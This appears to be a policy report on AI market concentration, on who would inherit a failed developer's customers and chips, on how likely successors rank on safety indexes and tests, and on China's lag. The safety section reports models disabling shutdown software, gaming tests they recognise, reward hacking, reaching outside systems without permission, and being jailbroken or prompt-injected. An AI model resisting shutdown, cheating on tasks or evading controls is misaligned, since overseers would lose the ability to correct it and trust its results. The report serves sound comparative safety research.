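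How far open models lag varies a good deal by release and also by task. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was only five weeks behind in January 2025, while Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind that November. Mantell and Stewart put the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, and report that open models struggled even with well-defined office work. All three of the models named here come from Chinese developers.

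Six months is not much protection against misuse. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Who has the customers

Anthropic leads among business customers on most of the available measures. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 44.8 per cent of the payments company's American business clients paid Anthropic in October, while 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Anthropic's lead is wider when measured by spending. It took 58.7 per cent of spending on model use in the week to 15 November, according to Ramp data quoted in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors. In Brazil, it took 56 per cent of AI spending on company cards from the payments firm Clara, according to Exame's *Claude passa o ChatGPT e fica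 com 56% do gasto com IA* (2026).

Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI came first and Google second, with Anthropic well behind.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
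| American businesses paying (Ramp) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Ramp's clients include many technology firms |
| Spending on model use (*Anthropic Aktie*, from Ramp) | 58.7% | 37.2% | Same clients, and a few very large spenders |
| Brazilian company cards (Exame) | 56% | 21.1% | Omits invoices and sales through cloud providers |
| Main platform for agents (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | Only 162 enterprises |

None of these covers consumers. OpenAI built its business on consumers and Anthropic on companies, so the table overstates Anthropic's position. Revenue avoids some of the sampling problems. *Anthropic Aktie* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. In autumn 2025 The Economist expected OpenAI to take in little more than $10 billion in all of 2025. But revenue includes sales to companies that resell the models inside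 their own products, so it is a poor guide to how many people would lose service if a developer closed.

Revenue also comes from surprisingly few buyers. In Ramp's data, 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of that 1 per cent are venture-backed start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites a Reuters report that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. However, Anthropic says the number of customers paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026, according to Big Technology. Even so, a fairly small number of buyers would decide where most of a failed developer's business went.

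Many Anthropic and OpenAI customers already pay both companies. Among Ramp's businesses, 56.8 per cent pay for AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore pay both, which is about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers and 70 per cent of OpenAI's. The overlap is smaller in Brazil, where Exame's figures imply that just over half of Anthropic's paying customers also pay OpenAI.

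A company with accounts at two AI developers might use one for its programmers and the other for occasional questions. If the first is displaced, the company still has to move its programmers' work to the second, which has to find enough chips to serve them.

### Who has the chips

Computing power is hard to break down by company because the leading developers rent much of theirs, often from competitors. Bogaart and colleagues track it by country and find that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. That figure doesn't show who uses it, since a chip in an Amazon data centre might be used by Amazon, Anthropic or a bank.

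When a developer fails, the owner of the data centre decides who uses its computing capacity next. If Anthropic disappeared, Google could take back the capacity it now rents to Anthropic and use it for Gemini, while Microsoft and Amazon could rent theirs to OpenAI. The new user would need some time to adapt, because software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it runs well on Google's.

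New computing capacity would soon make up for any chips taken out of use. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, and a developer using 15 per cent of it (an invented figure) stops and locks its chips away, the total in use would return to its old level in about two months. The field would stay two months behind where it would have been for as long as the chips were idle, but a voluntary stop would slow it much less than the developer's size suggests.

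### What keeps a leader in place

In an early economic analysis, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. They expected fierce competition among developers of less capable models.

Their main reason was scale. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose training costs $5 billion and serving a customer costs $500 a year. To cover both costs in a year, a developer with 10 million customers needs $1,000 from each, while one with 1 million needs $5,500. If the larger developer disappears and the smaller one inherits its customers, the smaller one's cost per customer falls to about $1,000. The advantage therefore goes to whichever developer is largest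 at the time.

This argument is weaker now than it looked in 2023. *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith, 2026) lists high variable costs among the worries about OpenAI's business. If serving a customer costs $5,000 instead of $500, the larger developer in the example needs $5,500 per customer to cover its costs, and the smaller one needs $10,000. The larger developer's cost advantage shrinks from more than fivefold to less than twofold.

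Vipra and Korinek also describe economies of scope, since a developer that has built one model can make specialised versions more cheaply than a newcomer can. Developers also need skilled researchers, chips and data, all of which are scarce. A developer with many users can see more of its model's mistakes, fix them and attract more users. A failed developer's customers would bring this information to their next supplier, but it would take months to build up again.

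AI-assisted research could become a more powerful advantage than any of these, because a developer whose models are better at AI research can build the next ones faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, a rating OpenAI gave it. Rivals may be able to use a model too once it is on sale, so the developer's advantage comes mostly from using models internally before it releases them, and from any it never releases. Fable 5.2 scored above Epoch's projected trend, which might be an early sign of faster progress, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

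Customers also stay because leaving means rewriting instructions, retesting systems and retraining staff. An enterprise that has built its agents on one company's platform has much more to redo than one that only sends questions to a model. In Marshall's survey, 69 per cent of the enterprises that had OpenAI's tools for building agents made them their main platform, compared with 38 per cent for Anthropic's. Contracts seem to be less of a barrier to leaving. Freedom Bunker quotes Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saying that big buyers seldom promise to spend more than usual and get discounts when they do. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts for customers who use up what they bought, and that this has given OpenAI an opening.

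Companies that already own popular products have an advantage in distribution. Google and Microsoft can add a model to those products and reach people who never chose an AI supplier. OpenAI has instead brought apps such as Spotify and Booking.com into ChatGPT. If OpenAI were displaced, Google's existing products would probably make it a strong candidate to take over OpenAI's consumers, even if its model ranked third at the time.

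OpenAI had all these advantages and still lost its lead among business customers in about a year. Its share of spending on the Brazilian cards fell from 42.8 to 21.1 per cent between October 2025 and October 2026, while Anthropic's rose from 8.2 to 56 per cent. In Ramp's American data, Anthropic's share of businesses rose from roughly 10 per cent at the start of 2025 to 44.8 per cent, passing OpenAI's in April 2026.

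This is good evidence that a newcomer can win a growing market, but weaker evidence that customers switch easily. The Brazilian firms' spending on OpenAI nearly tripled in the year its share halved, so most of the change came from new money going to Anthropic. Over half of the firms that first paid for AI in 2026 bought from Anthropic in their first month, compared with about one in twenty in 2025. If a leader vanished, its existing users would all have to leave at once, and neither set of figures covers a comparable event.

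### Removal and break-up in an invented market

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while ten firms with 10 per cent each score 1,000, because squaring gives large firms more weight.

If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest closes, the new market shares depend on the diversion ratios, the proportions of its customers that go to each rival. The simplest assumption is that customers move in proportion to the rivals' existing sizes. The rivals have 60 per cent between them, so the diversion ratio to the second-largest developer is 30 ÷ 60, or 50 per cent. It gains 20 of the closed developer's 40 points, which raises its market share from 30 to 50 per cent.

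| What happens to the largest firm | Shares afterwards (%) | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| It closes and customers move in proportion | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 3,890 |
| It closes and everyone goes to the second firm | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 |
| It closes and the survivors end up equal | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3,330 |
| A court splits it into two equal firms | 30, 20, 20, 20, 10 | 2,200 |

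In this market, closing the leader raises concentration wherever its customers go, and splitting it lowers concentration. A break-up is therefore better than a collapse for reducing concentration, provided both halves can stay in business. If the leader is dominant enough, however, closing it also lowers concentration. In a market with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the HHI is 5,200, and it falls to about 3,330 if the leader closes and the others share its customers equally.

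This is hard to apply to real developers because the result depends so much on what counts as the market. Ramp's spending shares give an HHI of about 4,800. If Anthropic closed and its customers moved to rivals in proportion to their current shares, OpenAI would have 90 per cent and the HHI would pass 8,000. Marshall's survey gives an HHI between 1,800 and 2,400, depending on who holds the remaining third of the market. On those figures, losing Anthropic would barely change who leads.

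It is also doubtful that customers would move to rivals in proportion to the rivals' present size. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies receive 70 per cent of business spending on AI coding. A programmer who lost Claude would look for the next-best coding tool, and Kan and colleagues' ranking suggests that this may not be GPT-6.2 Astra. SpaceXAI might gain more customers than its present size implies, since its share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, partly through coding. Good estimates of diversion ratios would require a survey of second choices or data from a long service outage.

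### If OpenAI failed

In The Economist's thought experiment of October 2025, Oracle was the main supplier to suffer, while some others had something to offset their losses. AMD might sell fewer chips, but OpenAI would no longer be able to claim AMD shares under their deal, so existing shareholders would keep more of the company. Nvidia's three largest customers, probably Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, made up 34 per cent of its sales and wanted more chips. When Oracle's market value jumped by $250 billion on news of its OpenAI contract, OpenAI's competitors Alphabet and Meta lost $40 billion between them, so The Economist reasoned that they might benefit from bad news for OpenAI.

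OpenAI has become much larger since then. In The Economist's account, its deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom came to about $500 billion, perhaps with some double counting. Parekh's late-2026 figure for OpenAI's commitments is $750 billion, and the company's value has risen from $500 billion to more than $1 trillion. A collapse would now cost shareholders at least twice as much and leave suppliers with about 50% more in unmet commitments.

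Other companies may also be less eager to take its chips. Ramp found that business spending on AI rose only 1.65 per cent in October, while the average price of model use fell 21 per cent in a month. Usage is still growing quickly, so somebody would want the chips, but each one may earn less than its owner planned.

The rent a successor would pay matters most to lenders, whom The Economist's account leaves out. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI rents a data centre for $10 billion a year, and the owner pays $6 billion a year on its loans. If OpenAI fails and Meta takes over the lease at $7 billion, the owner's profit shrinks but the bank still gets its money. If the best offer is $4 billion, the bank loses money too and will be slower to lend for the next data centre. The rivals that hoped to replace OpenAI would then find it harder to expand.

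In January 2026, Smith raised a similar worry that if OpenAI failed while AI as a whole succeeded, investors could be put off American AI for a while without good reason. He compared this scenario to Yahoo and BlackBerry, which lost early leads in industries that went on to thrive. In the first weeks after such a failure, investors might not know whether the company or the technology had failed, and would probably hold back until they did.

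The likely buyers depend on whether OpenAI is sold whole or in pieces. If it is sold in pieces, Oracle and the other companies that rent computing power to OpenAI would rent it to the highest bidder instead, probably one of Nvidia's three biggest customers or Google. Most business customers would turn to Anthropic, which the majority of them already pay. Anthropic could also afford to bid for the whole company, but it would then have about 96 per cent of the spending in Ramp's data, which would give a competition authority strong grounds to object. Microsoft or Amazon would face fewer objections, because neither has a leading model of its own. If either bought OpenAI, its successor would be much the same researchers working on the same models.

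## How the likely successors compare on safety

If a rival took over OpenAI's or Anthropic's business, the effect on safety would depend largely on how careful that rival was. Outsiders have to judge that from expert ratings, tests of the rival's models, and the rival's own rules and accidents.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, publishes it twice a year. The July edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The seven reviewers include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, governance specialists, and the president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They use evidence collected by the institute to grade the companies in the domains they know best, and each reviewer decides how much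 weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

On its scale, 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and anything below 0.7 is an F. The table shows the overall scores and three of the domains.

| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
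| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D− | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in existential safety, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. This category covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people.

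Some of the differences in the table, such as the 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba, are too small to mean much. OpenAI and Google are 0.27 apart, but readers can't check whether the reviewers disagreed by more than that, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The grades also change quickly. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta's grade has risen and those of OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen.

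The ranking depends partly on what companies publish. The current-harms domain relies least on company documents because it includes results from safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use. In that domain, Zhipu and Alibaba are a full grade ahead of Meta, which is fourth overall because it does better elsewhere. Three other domains (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing) consist mostly of policies and disclosures. Leaving them out and averaging the remaining letter grades cuts Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.38 to about 0.2 and puts Meta barely ahead of the two Chinese companies, but the order stays almost the same.

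The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering earns credit directly and gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not reply, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. But xAI's silence probably doesn't fully explain its fall. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and a company with a strong one would normally have published some safety research.

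Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators do measure whether a company agrees with a policy more than how careful it is, such as whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, the top-scoring company, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive said that he did not know how the military had used the system but that a human had made the final decision. Someone worried about government misuse might therefore rank the companies differently from someone worried about losing control of AI.

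For a study of displacement, the biggest gap in the evidence is on security. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much each company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. A successor with good policies but weak security could have a dangerous model stolen. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

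### What would make each company stop

A safety framework is useful in an emergency only if someone has the authority to stop a release and a clear rule for when to do so. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks, but executives can override it. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. xAI has set risk thresholds but has no procedure for deciding on a release when one is crossed, so the Future of Life Institute considers them effectively non-binding. The institute also wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones, and Meta to make its thresholds measurable and have its framework audited.

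Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a framework, and the institute asks Mistral to publish a full one. The Chinese companies must follow Chinese regulations. However, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess the dangers of a model's capabilities.

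Competitors' behaviour can also lead developers to loosen their safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cite what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

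A rule that depends on competitors can become stricter or looser when one of them disappears, even if nobody rewrites it. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if every competitor at that level has made a strong safety argument and Anthropic has not. Suppose OpenAI and Google had made such arguments but xAI and Anthropic had not. The promise would not apply while xAI remained at the frontier. If xAI left, Anthropic would have to wait until it could match the other two, unless a newcomer without a strong safety argument took xAI's place.

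OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind now say, as Anthropic does, that they could support a pause if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms others can verify. None of them has offered to stop first, and the proposals don't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. So if one of these companies replaced another, the successor's policy on pausing would be much the same.

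### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed or confirmed that models under test had accessed outside computer systems without permission. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, The Indian Express reports. Of the four American companies most likely to take a leader's place, all except xAI therefore have controls that are known to have failed.

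Incident counts are a poor way to rank the likely successors on safety. A developer that tests its models on harder computer-security tasks, or gives them more access to the internet, creates more chances for something to go wrong. The counts also leave out incidents that a developer doesn't notice or decides not to make public.

Suppose one developer runs 10,000 tests, checks every log and reports five cases of a model escaping. Another runs 500 tests, checks a tenth of its logs and reports none. If the second developer had two escapes, it would miss both about 81 per cent of the time. Its public record would then look cleaner than the first developer's, even though its models escaped in 0.4 per cent of tests, compared with 0.05 per cent for the first.

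A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per test, the kind of access the models had, and an outsider who could read the logs. It would also have to separate a stray request to a website from an intrusion that exposed somebody's data. Until developers publish that information, their response to an incident, such as pausing training, is probably better evidence of care than the number of incidents they report.

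### The same tests for different companies

Standard tests avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same tests on models from different developers and keeps the questions private so that nobody can train on them.

One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get credit for a task it hasn't done. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios each. The table combines its results with those in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

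| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Google's results vary too much from model to model to judge the company as a whole. If Google inherited OpenAI's customers and served them with Neon, they would get a model that cheats ten times as often as Astra. If Google used 3.8 Flash to save money, the cheating rate would be nearly eighty times Astra's.

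Google did best on a different test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads while working. Attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate was 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of its 17 benchmarks, but Gray Swan funds the public evaluations itself, and Nvidia's poor result doesn't suggest that Gray Swan favoured it.

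Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts would get past Astra's safeguards at least once about half the time, and Neon's about 95 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

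Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) describes a US government test in which Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all eventually gave investigators viable attack plans. It doesn't identify which model produced which plan, so it can't show whether one developer would make a safer successor than another.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers publish much less about safety. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found model-specific safety results for only 31 of them (3.6 per cent). Nine of those 31 had results available by the launch date. The companies may have run tests privately, and the count includes many models that were never near the frontier. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. More tellingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier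 text model with published tests for all three main dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Government testers have filled part of this gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished an assessment of Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 in July, three weeks after the model's release. It found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It described GLM-5.2's safeguards as "mixed", and they did not stop the model from helping to develop software for cyberattacks.

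CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. Despite its safeguards, it helped with these tasks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap in ability is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that always cooperates than from a stronger one that usually refuses.

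DeepSeek's record is mixed but improving. In October 2025, CAISI found its models more vulnerable than some American ones (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). DeepSeek has since replaced those models. A year later, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, including those involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

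The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when Fangcun's testers warned DeepSeek's model that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39 per cent of the time. That fell to 2 per cent when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model can follow a safety instruction but does not reliably behave that way without one, so a company using it would have to know which instructions to give.

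The true figures could be worse, because Fangcun noticed that the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. If models from different developers do this to different degrees, even a standard test can rank them wrongly.

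Faults found in testing are also harder to fix in open-weight models than in closed ones. The developer of a closed model can add a filter, suspend suspicious accounts or withdraw the model for everybody. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace copies people have already downloaded, so DeepSeek's improvements in V4.1 don't reach anyone still running V4. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so a test of the original shows only how it behaves before such changes.

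A business that runs an open-weight model can add its own safeguards. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, told reporters that such a business would want to know that the model was reasonably well behaved by default. If a displaced developer's customers switched to open-weight models, responsibility for safety would pass from one company to everyone who ran a copy. Even if 990 out of 1,000 hosts were careful, an attacker could still use one of the other ten or run the model at home.

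Openness and nationality explain only part of the differences between companies. Nvidia's Nemotron is American, and Grok 4.7 is both American and closed, yet each did very badly on at least one of Gray Swan's tests.

### Which successors can be ranked

The most consistent difference is between xAI and the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI has much lower expert ratings and weaker rules for stopping a release, and its model cheated at least twelve times as often as their best models. Anyone who expects xAI to take over much of either company's position has good reason to worry.

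OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to rank. Anthropic leads five of the index's six domains, but OpenAI leads in risk assessment and its newest model cheated least. Google is third in the index and first at resisting hidden instructions, but its results on avoiding cheating range from good to very poor. Google would probably be a more careful successor than xAI, but the evidence doesn't show how it compares with OpenAI.

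A rough calculation shows how much the choice of successor could matter. Leaving out the smaller developers, the average of Anthropic's and OpenAI's index scores is 2.51 when weighted by their shares of business spending in Ramp's data. The next table shows what the average would be if one of the two disappeared and a single successor took all its business.

| Company that disappears | Successor | Average index score |
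| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | Google | 2.11 |
| Anthropic | xAI | 1.28 |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Google | 2.41 |
| OpenAI | xAI | 1.88 |

If OpenAI replaced Anthropic, the average would fall by less than a quarter of a point, less than the gap between a C and a C+. If xAI replaced Anthropic, the average would fall more than five times as far. An index score isn't a probability of catastrophe, and this calculation assumes that the successor would be just as careful as before once its rival was gone.

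The Chinese and open-weight developers are hard to rank, even roughly. Zhipu and Moonshot have weak safeguards against cyberattacks, but Moonshot isn't in the index, and Zhipu did better than Meta in the index's current-harms domain. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have too few independent test results to compare with the rest. DeepSeek has detailed results, but Fangcun compared DeepSeek's model mainly with the company's earlier ones. Ranking these companies would require running the same tests on all their newest models, including versions deliberately retrained to remove the safeguards.

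## Whether China would gain if a US developer fell

American politicians often use a national version of the replaceability argument, in which China is the careless successor. It mixes the claim that China would take the lead if one American company fell with the claim that it would do so if they all slowed down. The first claim depends mainly on how far the remaining American developers are ahead of the Chinese ones. The second depends on whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace with fewer American advances to learn from.

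### How far behind Chinese models are

In most recent tests, the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months on its capabilities index from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that time was American.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar answer in spring 2026 using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty from the results, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, CAISI's scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

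The tests DeepSeek chose to report imply a gap of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from tests DeepSeek left out. On GPQA-Diamond, a published set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only computer-security skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks, but nearly seven months behind on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

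The gap looks much smaller when people compare answers side by side. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had passed Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford University estimate that the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) explains that this percentage comes from Arena scores of 1,503 and 1,464. It means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the standard formula for such scores, people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The gap may also look small because people ask questions that both models can answer well.

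Even with a single index, the gap in months depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months to gain. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, because developers release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have exactly the same score.

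### If one American company fell

The leading American companies are usually only weeks apart, and much closer to each other than to any Chinese rival. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 for Google's third-placed model. If Anthropic and OpenAI both disappeared overnight, Google's model would still be 13 points ahead of Moonshot's. Losing one company would therefore reduce the American lead but not end it.

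China has more developers that could replace one that failed. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A series of failures would therefore hurt the United States more than China.

The fall of one company could also slow the whole industry if investors lost confidence or Congress passed new laws. This concern is a form of the second claim, because the harm to America's position would come from the effects on the other companies.

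### What could move to China

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this advantage would give American developers a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If the fallen developer had used a fifth of American computing power (an invented share) and nobody took over its chips, American computing power would fall from 16 to 12.8 times China's, and the lead would shorten by about a month. In practice, other American companies would probably rent most of the chips.

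Export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to get the chips instead. The most advanced chip they can buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some Chinese companies have rented better chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt. If an American developer failed while renting chips in one of those countries, the owner of the data centre would be looking for a new tenant, which could be a Chinese company. The licence rule may not prevent this, because it covers shipments and the chips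 would already be there.

Chinese developers also learn from American models, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Followers can also adopt techniques that a leader has already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, read published research and use spies to steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely.

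The fall of one American developer would hardly affect Chinese companies' ability to build on the leader's work, because they could build on its successor's. They would benefit if the successor did less to prevent distillation of its models.

The fallen company's model weights are a bigger worry. If somebody stole them, or the company published them before closing, Chinese developers could immediately have a frontier model. They would still need chips and skilled researchers to build the next one, so the benefit would shrink as American rivals built better models. An open sale of the weights to a Chinese buyer is much less likely, since the president can block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

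Some Chinese employees of a fallen American developer might go home too, especially if the government had also made their visas hard to renew. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. But most of the developer's Chinese employees would have good reasons to join an American rival instead, because American companies have far more chips and money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

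People and assets could also go to a third country. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

### If every American company slowed down

President Trump objects to a slowdown of the whole industry. In September 2026, after the heads of several American developers called for one, he wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR. David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, has put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Bessent argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

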